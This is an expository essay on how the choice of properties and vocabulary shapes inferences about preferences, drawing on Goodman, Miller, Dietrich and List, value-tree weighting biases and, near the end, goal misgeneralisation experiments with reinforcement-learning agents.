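Under A3, the shopper values a quantum computer and an ordinary one equally if she can't name a property that separates them. This is close to Dietrich and List's Axiom 1 if salience is read as awareness. A2 lets her pay more for the quantum computer because it falls under a concept she knows. A1 alone also lets her prefer one object to another when she can't express any difference between them. Halpern and Piermont give the example of people who buy a stock because they see others buying it and assume it must have some good property they can't identify. They add that this kind of reasoning seems to contribute to the high valuation of some cryptocurrencies.

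A concept can sometimes stand in for a property the agent can't name. In one example, a buyer wants a particular computer only if it has property $Q$ (here a single property, not the concept above), but neither she nor the seller is aware of $Q$. They are aware of another property, $P$, and of the concept "quantum computer". The example has three possible worlds, and "quantum computer" has a different definition in the third.

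| State | Has $P$ | Has $Q$ | Counts as a quantum computer | Buyer wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |

She can't ask for a computer with $Q$. If she asks for a quantum computer, she will get the wrong machine in state 3. But if the contract says that she buys the computer only if it has $P$ and counts as a quantum computer, she gets it only in state 1, which is what she wants. Halpern and Piermont prove a general version of this result. If both parties are aware of the same things, consider only finitely many states possible and have preferences that satisfy A1 and A2, they can always write a contract that both accept and that leaves no mutually beneficial trade undone. If their preferences also satisfy A3 and each knows what the other is aware of, the contract doesn't need to mention concepts. When each side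 cares about a property that the other has never heard of, there may be no such contract that either could propose.

Ordinary shoppers often rely on concepts like this. Someone who buys only jackets that meet a safety standard can avoid harmful coatings without knowing what is in them. She trusts whoever wrote the standard, and so extends her preferences to a property she couldn't describe. If the standard changes, or never meant what she supposed, her choices won't match her values and she won't notice. The same would happen to the buyer in state 3 without the extra condition.

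Partial awareness therefore lets someone act on a value before she can say exactly what it attaches to. In the contract example, Halpern and Piermont simply assume the value, giving the buyer higher utility when the computer has $Q$, although she has never heard of $Q$. They leave how awareness changes to later work, so their logic doesn't describe what happens when someone explains the property to her. She might find that it was what she wanted all along, or that she doesn't care about it.

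## How the choice of properties affects the result

The cake-eater judged cakes by whether they were sweet, healthy and, later, vegan, and we took that list of properties for granted. A different list can describe the same cakes just as fully but lead us to different conclusions about what she will prefer. Replacing "vegan" with "non-vegan" already changed which of her preferences Axiom 2 preserved, though it didn't change the result under Axiom 3. More thorough changes to the list also affect Axiom 3 and separability.

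### Grue emeralds and Minnesotan weather

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that predictions depend on vocabulary. For some future time $t$, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence thus seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after $t$ will be blue.

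"Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language we start with. Let "bleen" apply to objects that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to them the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, because people have based many predictions on it and none on "grue".

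In 1974, David Miller made a similar argument against attempts to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. Suppose we describe the weather only by whether a day is hot, rainy and windy. We can call a day "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. "Hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" distinguish the same eight kinds of day as "hot", "rainy" and "windy". The definitions also work in reverse, since a day is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness points out that, because of this symmetry, we can't reject the new vocabulary on purely logical grounds.

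Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted a cold, rainy, windy day and made one mistake. Another predicted a cold, dry, still day and made three. In the new vocabulary, today is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecaster predicted a day that is none of these, so that forecast now contains three mistakes. The second predicted a cold day that is both Minnesotan and Arizonan, so that forecast contains only one. The change of vocabulary reverses which forecast has fewer mistakes, although neither prediction has changed.

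### One preference in two vocabularies

The same exchange of vocabulary causes trouble for preferences. Suppose a walker's utility for a day is the number of the properties hot, rainy and windy that it has. If $h$, $r$ and $w$ are 1 when the day has the property and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$U=h+r+w.$$

With $m$ for Minnesotan and $a$ for Arizonan, the same utility function becomes

$$U=\begin{cases}1+m+a & \text{if the day is hot,}\\ 2-m-a & \text{if it is cold.}\end{cases}$$

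| Day | Properties in the first vocabulary | Properties in the second vocabulary | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | $h, r, w$ | $h, m, a$ | 3 |
| hot, rainy, still | $h, r$ | $h, m$ | 2 |
| hot, dry, windy | $h, w$ | $h, a$ | 2 |
| hot, dry, still | $h$ | $h$ | 1 |
| cold, rainy, windy | $r, w$ | none | 2 |
| cold, rainy, still | $r$ | $a$ | 1 |
| cold, dry, windy | $w$ | $m$ | 1 |
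| cold, dry, still | none | $m, a$ | 0 |

Each day keeps its utility, so the ranking of complete descriptions survives the translation, but separability is lost. In the first vocabulary, rain adds 1 to the utility of any day, whereas in the second, being Minnesotan adds 1 to a hot day and subtracts 1 from a cold one. In Dietrich and List's notation, with capital letters for the properties, $\{H,M\}>\{H\}$ but $\varnothing>\{M\}$, which violates separability.

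"Hot" belongs to both vocabularies, but its separate effect differs between them. In the first, heat always adds 1. In the second, comparing a hot day with a cold one "other things being equal" means keeping Minnesotan and Arizonan fixed, which requires changing both the rain and the wind. Heat then adds 3 if the day is both Minnesotan and Arizonan, adds 1 if it is only one of these, and subtracts 1 if it is neither.

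The choice of properties matters when we have to extend the walker's preferences to cases we haven't observed, but not if we already know how she ranks all eight kinds of day. Suppose we have observed her choices only on hot days, where she likes rain and wind. On hot days, "rainy" and "Minnesotan" apply to exactly the same cases, and so do "windy" and "Arizonan". One analyst assumes that her preferences are separable in the vocabulary with "rainy" and "windy", and predicts that her favourite cold day will be rainy and windy. Another assumes separability in the vocabulary with "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", and predicts that it will be dry and still. From the same evidence and the same rule, they rank the four kinds of cold day in exactly opposite orders. This is Goodman's puzzle applied to preferences, with the change from hot to cold in place of the time $t$.

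The first analyst is right about this walker, but the second would be right about many other people. Someone who enjoys rain and wind in the heat because they cool her down will probably hate both in the cold. Her preferences are not separable over "hot", "rainy" and "windy", but they may well be separable over "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan".

The same is true of the breakfast-eater, who likes sugar in a treat but not in a healthy cake. Call a cake "suitably sweetened" ($F$) if it is either sweet or healthy but not both. Her ranking, which was $\{H\}>\{S,H\}>\{S\}>\varnothing$, becomes

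$$\{H,F\}>\{H\}>\{F\}>\varnothing.$$

This ranking is separable and has the same form as the original cake-eater's, with "suitably sweetened" in place of "sweet". Separability now implies that the baker's new sweet and healthy cake ranks below the cake that is only healthy, rather than first.

Any strict ranking of eight kinds of day is separable in some vocabulary. We can number the days from 7 for the best to 0 for the worst and write each number as a three-digit binary number. A day has the first property if its first digit is 1, and the second and third properties are defined in the same way. If we give these properties weights of 4, 2 and 1, adding up the weights of the properties each day has reproduces the ranking. We therefore learn nothing from the claim that someone's preferences are separable until we know which properties are meant.

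### Natural properties

An obvious reply is that "rainy" is a real property and "Minnesotan" is an artificial one. David Lewis developed an influential version of this idea in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). On his view, a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and others are less natural the more complicated they are to define in terms of these. He applied this to the interpretation of desires. Someone's behaviour may fit both a desire to live a long time and a desire to live a long time unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought we should attribute the first desire to her because it is about a more natural property.

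This is a sensible default, and it would be hard to understand anyone without something like it. But it doesn't reliably pick out the properties over which someone's preferences are separable. A person buying shoes cares that the left one is a size 42 if and only if the right one is. This condition has the same logical form as "Minnesotan", yet nobody would find it odd to want. Most properties that matter to shoppers, such as "comfortable" or "polite", are also so far removed from mass and charge that comparing the lengths of their definitions is hopeless in practice.

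The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem for the parallel reply to Miller, which is that we may not know which properties are the natural ones. It suggests assigning probabilities to the candidates and averaging over them. Suppose we assign 0.8 to the hypothesis that the walker we have observed only on hot days counts the properties hot, rainy and windy, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that she counts hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. On the first hypothesis, a cold day with rain and wind is worth 2 more to her than a cold day with neither, and on the second it is worth 2 less. The expected difference is $0.8\times2-0.2\times2=1.2$, so we should guess that she prefers the rain and wind. This method reflects our uncertainty much better than relying on one vocabulary does, but the prediction depends heavily on the probabilities, and her choices on hot days can't help us set them.

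Another reply to Miller is that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. In the first vocabulary, a cold, rainy, windy day differs from a hot, rainy, windy one in a single respect, so the two are neighbours. In the second, they differ in all three respects. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are its neighbours, the translation between the vocabularies must fail somewhere. But if we apply this reply to preferences, changing vocabulary no longer counts as re-describing the same world. We then can't ask whether the walker's values survive the change, because she has no alternatives in common with a speaker of the other language. The encyclopedia includes a similar worry that rival scientific theories would become impossible to compare.

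Barnes, a philosopher of science, answers Miller by measuring scientific progress by approximate causal explanation instead of approximate truth. Causal explanation also helps with preferences. If we know that the walker likes rain on hot days because it cools her, we can predict, before she has been out on a cold day, that she will dislike rain in the cold. This is close to Schwarz's distinction between things that matter to someone and facts that show how to get them. Under that distinction, rain is only a means to being comfortable. An analyst who lists the things that ultimately matter is more likely to find properties whose effects stay the same across cases. But people can also care about how their ultimate ends fit together, so even this list may not make their preferences separable.

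### Differences that could justify a preference

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes a different restriction, on how finely to divide outcomes. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

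If we always allow this reply, we can explain away any cycle, and the requirement that preferences be transitive rules out nothing. Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could justify a preference between them. Maurice is therefore rational if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Otherwise, the two ways of staying at home count as one outcome, and his preferences form a cycle.

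The rule correctly treats the red and blue buses as the same option, since the difference in colour doesn't justify a preference between them for most commuters. It also excludes properties like "being this apple in this basket", which would let a theorist explain any choice. But it doesn't settle which vocabulary to use in Miller's example, because "hot, rainy, windy" and "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" divide days into the same eight kinds, and the rule only determines which outcomes count as different.

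Deciding which differences justify a preference also requires a view about what is worth caring about. In an example from Dietrich and List, one moral theory ranks distributions of goods by how much the worst-off person gets, and another by how much the best-off person gets. Both theories can use the same weighing relation, on which more is better, and disagree only about whose share is a relevant property.

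### Properties as sets and as descriptions

Defining properties as something other than words might avoid the dependence on vocabulary. Dietrich and List consider two definitions. A property can be the set of alternatives that have it, so that redness is the set of red alternatives. Or it can be a description, such as "being red", which picks out a set but isn't identical to it. They choose descriptions because this is mathematically more general, and note that their theorems hold either way.

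Treating properties as sets removes some of the dependence on wording. "Rainy" and "hot if and only if Minnesotan" pick out the same days, so they count as one property. But "Minnesotan" still picks out a set of four kinds of day, just as "rainy" does, and the sets themselves give no basis for choosing which belongs on the list of properties.

Sets can also leave out distinctions that matter for new cases. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, the election candidates who are at least 50 years old are also the ones with at least 25 years of political experience. If properties are sets, these are one property. Suppose a voter prefers the candidates who have it, and then a 45-year-old who entered politics at 20 joins the race. The voter's preference now depends on whether she cared about age or experience, which the old set doesn't distinguish. Defining the sets over all possible candidates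 would separate the two properties, but it again assumes that we can list every possibility in advance.

Descriptions distinguish age from experience, but they also distinguish properties that differ only in wording. A shopper may prefer a packet of mince described as "75% lean" to one described as "25% fat", although every packet that fits one description fits the other. Schwarz argues that Dietrich and List need properties this fine-grained to explain framing effects, in which people's choices change with the wording of a problem. He adds that knowing the outcome and which properties are salient may then not be enough to determine a list of properties.

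This objection seems weaker if the wording varies only between contexts. "75% lean" is salient in a shop that advertises lean meat, and "25% fat" is salient in one that warns about fat, but in either shop every packet with the same contents has the salient property. The objection is more serious if two packets with the same contents but different labels sit side by side. Both packets fit both descriptions, so Axiom 1 requires the shopper to be indifferent between them, but she may well not be. A defender could add the property "has a label that reads 75% lean", which only one packet has. That predicts her choice, but if all she wants is a healthy dinner, the label is not among her reasons for preferring one packet, and a friend shopping for her should ignore it.

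### When jade turned out to be two minerals

The old descriptions still apply in all of these examples, but sometimes a description that someone values turns out to cover more than one thing. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that jade was two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, with different chemical compositions and crystal structures. Both are tough, take a fine polish and can be green.

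Suppose a collector who loves jade learns this. She could go on in several ways.

| What she values afterwards | What would favour this |
|---|---|
| Both minerals equally | She cared about something both have, such as their toughness or their fine polish |
| Only one of them | She cared about something only one has, such as nephrite's much longer history in Chinese carving |
| Both, but one more than the other | She cared about several things, and the minerals share only some of them |
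| Anything that looks and feels like jade | She would be just as happy with a glass copy if she couldn't tell the difference |
| Neither | She valued jade because she believed it was a single pure substance |

De Blanc's translation method would select the first row. If both minerals behave as the old model predicted jade would, both correspond to the old "jade", and each gets the old utility. This is a reasonable default because it keeps all the old rankings and gives every piece in the shop a position. But it would treat every collector in the table the same way, because it doesn't use their reasons.

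Dietrich and List's axioms determine less. Suppose "jadeite" and "nephrite" become salient to the collector. Axiom 3 preserves her rankings among the jadeite pieces, among the nephrite pieces, and among the pieces that are neither. It doesn't cover a comparison between a jade bowl and a quartz one, because they differ in a newly salient property, so it allows her preference for jade over quartz to change, though that is probably the preference she would most expect to keep.

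Finding out what "jade" means would not settle the matter either. Hilary Putnam, who used the example in 1975, held that the word applies to both minerals. The collector can agree with him and still discover that she has only ever loved nephrite. Jaegwon Kim pointed out in 1992 that if every sample of jade we had examined was jadeite, our observations would not support general claims about jade, because we would have no evidence about nephrite. Similarly, if every piece the collector has handled was nephrite, her delight in them is poor evidence that she would enjoy jadeite.

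The best evidence would be about her reasons, such as how she reacted when a favourite piece turned out to be glass, or whether she ever asked where a stone came from. This could rule out some rows of the table but may still leave more than one. Two collectors with identical shelves could reasonably make different choices. A collector who had never separated the stone's beauty from its history may find that nothing she cared about before decides between them.

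Jade is also a fairly mild case, because "jadeite or nephrite" is a definite property that every old piece either has or lacks. Some properties don't have such a replacement. Suppose two sisters on different planets want to open their letters at exactly the same moment. According to relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference, and no frame is privileged. The sisters can't keep the old property, but they could choose a frame, or decide that they really wanted neither of them to know the contents long before the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that velocity and mass in classical physics similarly differ from their relativistic counterparts, so a goal that mentions either may need the same kind of decision.

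### Splitting an attribute

A collector who decides to value both minerals equally could still make a mistake when she puts this into practice. If a dealer asks her to rate the importance of price, age, jadeite and nephrite, she may give the two minerals more weight together than she used to give jade. (Features that researchers extract from neural networks can also split into finer ones.)

Decision analysts have studied this effect with value trees, in which each broad objective branches into more specific attributes. People give each attribute a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the value of an option is the weighted sum of its scores. An objective's weight is by definition the sum of its attributes' weights, so describing the objective in more detail should not change its weight.

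Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether describing an objective in more detail changes the weight people give it. They divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes, and people gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several ways of asking for the weights, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred them from judgements of whole options. They suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more salient and easier to bring to mind.

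*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives figures from a later experiment with two objectives, A and B. When people weighted each objective as a whole, the average weights were 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B. When A had two parts and B had four, the weights for A's parts added up to 0.36 and those for B's parts to 0.64.

These figures are close to what we would get if people simply gave every item on the form the same weight, which is 0.50 each for the wholes, and 0.33 and 0.67 for the parts. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this idea to estimate and correct the bias. The model assumes that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little towards their real preferences. In a simple version, the weight someone reports is

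$$\text{reported}=\lambda\times\text{equal share}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{real weight}.$$

Pöyhönen's averages fit this formula if $\lambda$ is 0.66 and the real weight of A is about 0.41. People would then move only a third of the way from equal weights to their real ones. Two figures can't test a formula with two unknowns, but the calculation shows how an analyst could correct for the effect.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, challenged the earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. A shift in the averages means that at least some people were inconsistent, because if everyone's weights for the parts had added up to their weight for the whole, the averages would have done so too. But the shift doesn't show how many people were inconsistent, or whether their weights all changed in the same direction. One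 person in Pöyhönen's averages gave attribute A almost the same weight as a whole (0.23) as in parts (0.21). For others, splitting an attribute lowered its weight instead of raising it.

This last finding is hard to explain if detail only makes an attribute more salient. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, the experiment by Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen that produced these figures, suggests another cause. People's answers mainly reflect how they rank attributes, not how much more one matters than another, and analysts then scale the answers to add up to 1.

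Splitting an attribute can raise or lower its total weight, even when a person's preferences stay the same and her answers are perfectly consistent. This can happen with SMARTER, a method that asks only for a ranking of the attributes. It gives two attributes weights of 0.75 and 0.25 according to their rank, and three attributes roughly 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Suppose a shopper's real weights for a rain jacket are 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for waterproofing. SMARTER gives cost 0.75. If the analyst splits cost into purchase price and upkeep, each with a real weight of 0.3, waterproofing ranks first and gets 0.61, while the two kinds of cost together get only 0.39. If the analyst instead splits waterproofing into two equal parts, its total weight rises from 0.25 to 0.39.

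People often answer in this way even when a method requires numbers. In Pöyhönen's example, someone who has to start by giving the least important of four attributes 10 points rates them 10, 20, 40 and 70. If she has to start by giving the most important one 100 points instead, she rates them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the weight of her top attribute falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

People may have good reason to change their weights when a property is split. If a form replaces "safety" with "safety in a crash" and "safety in a fire", a car buyer may remember that she is terrified of fire, and her new weights may be closer to what she cares about. The evidence that answers follow ranks and starting numbers suggests that much of the effect doesn't come from people recognizing what they care about, but we can't tell the cause from a change in the totals alone.

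Most of this evidence comes from students with no stake in the decision. Pöyhönen noted in 1998 that nobody had reported these biases in real applications, and thought one simple reason was that nobody had looked. She found smaller biases among people who had learned how the method worked, but called this result very preliminary because the groups were small. Hämäläinen and Alaja studied training in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, with local residents and students as participants (*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, 2008).

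Pöyhönen recommends that analysts ask for weights in more than one way and have people reconsider any answers that don't match. The jade collector could weight jade as a whole and then weight its two minerals separately. If the totals differ, she can ask whether learning about the minerals changed how much she cares about jade, or whether the totals differ only because the second list had an extra entry.

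## Whether choices reveal which properties matter

A collector who has only handled nephrite can't tell from her past choices whether she would also enjoy jadeite. Anyone inferring another person's values from that person's choices has the same difficulty. Two people may rank every familiar alternative in the same order for different reasons, then disagree about the first unfamiliar one. This is an identification problem, because several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't rule any of them out.

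### Coffee in red cups

In Schwarz's café example, coffee comes in red cups and tea in blue ones. Let $t$ be how much more a customer values coffee than tea, and $c$ how much more she values a red cup than a blue one. If she orders coffee, we learn only that $t+c$ is positive. If the café swaps the cups, her choice will depend on $t-c$.

| Customer | $t$ | $c$ | Preference for coffee now | Preference for coffee after the swap |
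|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Cleo | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

All three order coffee every morning and would pay the same amount extra for it, so neither a year of orders nor a change in prices would show how they differ. After the swap, Ben orders tea, but Ann and Cleo still order coffee. We could tell Ann and Cleo apart by offering them coffee in a cup of either colour. Ann wouldn't mind which she got, and Cleo would take the blue one.

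Dietrich and List (2016) turn this kind of comparison into a definition. Suppose an agent is willing to choose an option with properties $S$ when the only alternative has properties $T$. If adding a property to just one option, or removing it from just one, makes her unwilling to choose the first, her choices reveal that the property is salient. Both choices must be made in contexts with the same context properties. If she chooses moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day, for example, that doesn't show whether she cares about UV protection on a sunny one.

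The definition is meant for a "diverse" set of contexts. Whenever the agent can face a choice between two combinations of properties, she must also be able to face it with any of the option properties removed from both. If we describe the drinks by the properties "coffee" and "red", removing "red" leaves a choice between coffee and tea, both in blue cups, and removing "coffee" leaves a choice between tea in a red cup and tea in a blue one. The café offers neither of these choices.

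It is also much easier to show that a property matters than that it doesn't, because one pair of choices can be enough to show that it does. But if properties interact, as sweetness and health do for the breakfast-eater, a property may make no difference in one combination and a large difference in another. With 20 yes-or-no properties, showing that one of them never matters could take a test in each of the $2^{19}=524{,}288$ combinations of the other 19. One test is enough if her preferences are separable, but we would already have to know that they are.

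### When choices have a reason-based explanation

Dietrich and List prove that an agent's choices have a reason-based explanation, relative to a given list of properties, if and only if they meet two conditions. The first is that she treats available options with the same listed properties alike. The second connects her choices across contexts. One combination of properties "matches" another if, in some context, she chooses an option with the first while an option with the second is available. The second condition requires her to choose a combination in any context where it is available and matches every combination available there.

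The combinations include properties of the context as well as of the option. Suppose a customer takes the coffee and refuses the tea on Monday, then does the reverse on Tuesday. If the list contains only "coffee" and "red", her choices violate the second condition. Her Monday choice implies that the coffee is at least as good as the tea, so she should have been willing to choose it on Tuesday too. Adding "it is Tuesday" to the list removes the violation, because the two days then have different context properties and the conditions no longer require her choices to be consistent between them.

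Researchers can use the theorem to test one list of properties at a time. Dietrich and List suggest asking whether a car buyer's choices fit a list of colours, a list of status-related properties, or a list covering speed and price. The test rules out any list that doesn't fit the choices, but several lists may fit. In the café example, the choices fit a list containing only "coffee" and also a list containing only "red".

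Even a single list can allow more than one explanation. One explanation is that size becomes salient to Coco when he smells chocolate. Another is that size and the presence of chocolate are always salient to him, and his weighing relation ranks fruit by size only in combinations that include chocolate. Dietrich and List prove that any explanation with shifting attention has a counterpart with constant attention that fits the same choices.

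They offer three kinds of criteria for choosing between explanations. We can prefer explanations that treat a property as salient only if it makes an observable difference to choices, prefer simpler explanations, or use evidence other than choices, such as what people say. The first two don't help much in the café example. Taste and colour never vary separately, so no observed choice shows the effect of either one alone. The explanation that cites only taste is as simple as the one that cites only colour, and both are simpler than the true explanation of Cleo's choices.

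### Predicting choices in new contexts

Which explanation we pick matters most when we use it to make predictions. Dietrich and List's three prediction rules all start from an explanation of the choices observed so far, but differ in how much they rely on it.

- **Cautious.** This rule makes a prediction only if the new context offers exactly the same combinations of listed properties as some observed context. It is accurate as long as the agent's choices in all contexts, old and new, have some reason-based explanation. We don't need to know which one.
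- **Semi-courageous.** The new context must have the same context properties as an observed one, and the options as the agent perceives them must be the same as in some observed context, possibly a different one. This rule is accurate if our explanation of the old choices also extends to the new ones.
- **Courageous.** The new context needs to share only those context properties that, on our explanation, affect what is salient. This rule is accurate if our explanation extends to the new choices and no further context properties affect salience there.

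Suppose our list of properties contains "coffee", "red" and a context property, "music is playing". The café has never played music, and the customer has always chosen coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue one. Either taste alone or colour alone can explain these choices.

| New morning | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No music, usual cups | coffee | coffee | coffee |
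| Music, usual cups | – | – | coffee |
| No music, swapped cups | – | coffee if taste, tea if colour | coffee if taste, tea if colour |
| Music, swapped cups | – | – | coffee if taste, tea if colour |

The cautious rule makes the same predictions under either explanation, but only because it makes none where the explanations disagree. The other two rules do make predictions about the swapped cups, but those predictions depend entirely on which explanation we started with. On the three tests, these two rules gain coverage but risk losing fidelity.

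Dietrich and List mention an even bolder rule that makes a prediction whenever the weighing relation ranks one of the perceived options at the top. Suppose we have seen Bonnie choose big fruit over medium and medium over small, but have never seen her choose among all three sizes. The courageous rule makes no prediction about a basket with all three, while the bolder rule predicts that she will take the big one.

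How much we should trust an explanation depends on the contexts in which the choices were observed. Dietrich and List write that a large and representative mix of contexts, such as a sizeable random sample, may be good evidence that an agent's choices will keep fitting the same pattern. But even a large random sample of mornings at the café contains no swapped cups. The sample has to represent the contexts in which we want to predict choices, and for an unfamiliar item we often can't get such a sample. In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, an early version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2013) conclude that psychological accuracy matters greatly for prediction. An explanation that fits the old choices by coincidence is likely to fail in new contexts.

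### Moral theories that permit the same acts

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, apply the same model to moral theories, replacing an agent's choices with the options a theory permits in each context. These verdicts are explained by which properties are morally relevant in each context and how sets of those properties weigh against one another. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available alternative.

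In one of Dietrich and List's examples, which draws on work by Larry Temkin and Alex Voorhoeve, an agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Dietrich and List suppose that these options produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. On one theory, only total welfare matters. On another, it also matters whether an option is disrespectful, meaning that someone would lose far more under it than anyone else would under any alternative, and every disrespectful option ranks below every respectful one.

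| Available options | Permitted if only welfare matters | Permitted if disrespect matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal illness, considerable impairment | considerable | considerable |
| Considerable impairment, slight impairment | slight | slight |
| Terminal illness, slight impairment | slight | terminal |

Someone who had seen only the first two verdicts couldn't tell which theory produced them. The third choice pairs two options from the earlier choices for the first time, and helping the billions becomes disrespectful only because the alternative is to save a life.

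Some theories permit the same acts in every possible context but differ on which properties matter. Dietrich and List give two such versions of ethical egoism, which requires each person to pursue her own welfare. In one version, different properties matter for different agents: Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing, and Ben's when Ben is. In the other, the same property, "the agent's own welfare", matters for everyone. Because both versions permit the same acts, we cannot distinguish them by their verdicts.

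Dietrich and List also ask which features of a theory we can infer from its verdicts. We can't infer whether the same properties matter in every context, because any theory whose relevant properties vary has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts with fixed properties. Some verdicts do show that something besides properties of the options alone must matter, as Pauline's polite choices of fruit did. We can infer other features only if we hold the list of properties fixed. If we can define new properties freely, we can rewrite any theory so that just one property of each option matters. Similarly, whether the preference in the weather example was separable depended on the vocabulary.

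Dietrich and List report that the philosopher James Dreier sees little at stake between theories with the same verdicts, but they think anyone who cares about moral reasons should disagree. Dreier's view is reasonable for theories that agree in every possible context, as the two versions of egoism do. But people usually compare theories on a limited set of cases, and agreement on those cases is much weaker evidence that the theories will agree on others.

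### The coin at the end of the level

Machine learning has a close counterpart. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Two rewards can agree in every training environment and come apart later, and the agent may then pursue the wrong one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a different goal. If $R$ is the intended reward, $R'$ another reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones, the agent's behaviour $\pi$ satisfies

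$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}},\qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'},$$

where $\pi^R$ is the behaviour that maximises $R$.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence. The agent might also have been heading for the wall, which would have fitted the training data equally well, but further experiments favoured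 "move right" over this explanation.

Another experiment closely resembles the coffee cup example. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way. Its training gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape, because the reward fits both collecting yellow objects and collecting lines. Langosco and colleagues therefore call this a misgeneralised goal only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

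In a third environment, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had apparently learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a few mornings with swapped cups would reveal what a customer wants. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment, and agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But data that distinguish two goals don't always lead an agent to the right one. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, originally in the top right corner, Langosco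 and colleagues placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions. The agent still partly relied on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal in *CoinRun* without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their agent recorded the start of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, compared the images with its training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical image for each candidate and choose the intended one. They tested four agents on 50,000 new levels.

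| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximises the candidate a person picked | 71.7% |

As the first row shows, a score of 59.1% is little better than that of an agent that ignores the coin, since the coin is often in its path. The agent in the last row does substantially better, and would turn back for a coin it had passed. But the result covers one game, the algorithm is proprietary, and the company that owns it ran the test. The best agent also needed a person to choose between the candidates, and that choice is new information about the goal even though it isn't a reward.

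That answer gave only one bit of information, which was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two. If any subset of 20 properties might matter, there are about a million possibilities, and any method that relies on yes-or-no questions will sometimes need at least 20 answers to find the right one.

### Asking about features as well as choices

Asking people why they chose as they did is more direct. Every order in the café gives the same information, $t+c>0$. If Ann says she likes the taste and doesn't care about the cup, we learn that $t>0$ and $c=0$, and can predict her order after the swap before it happens.

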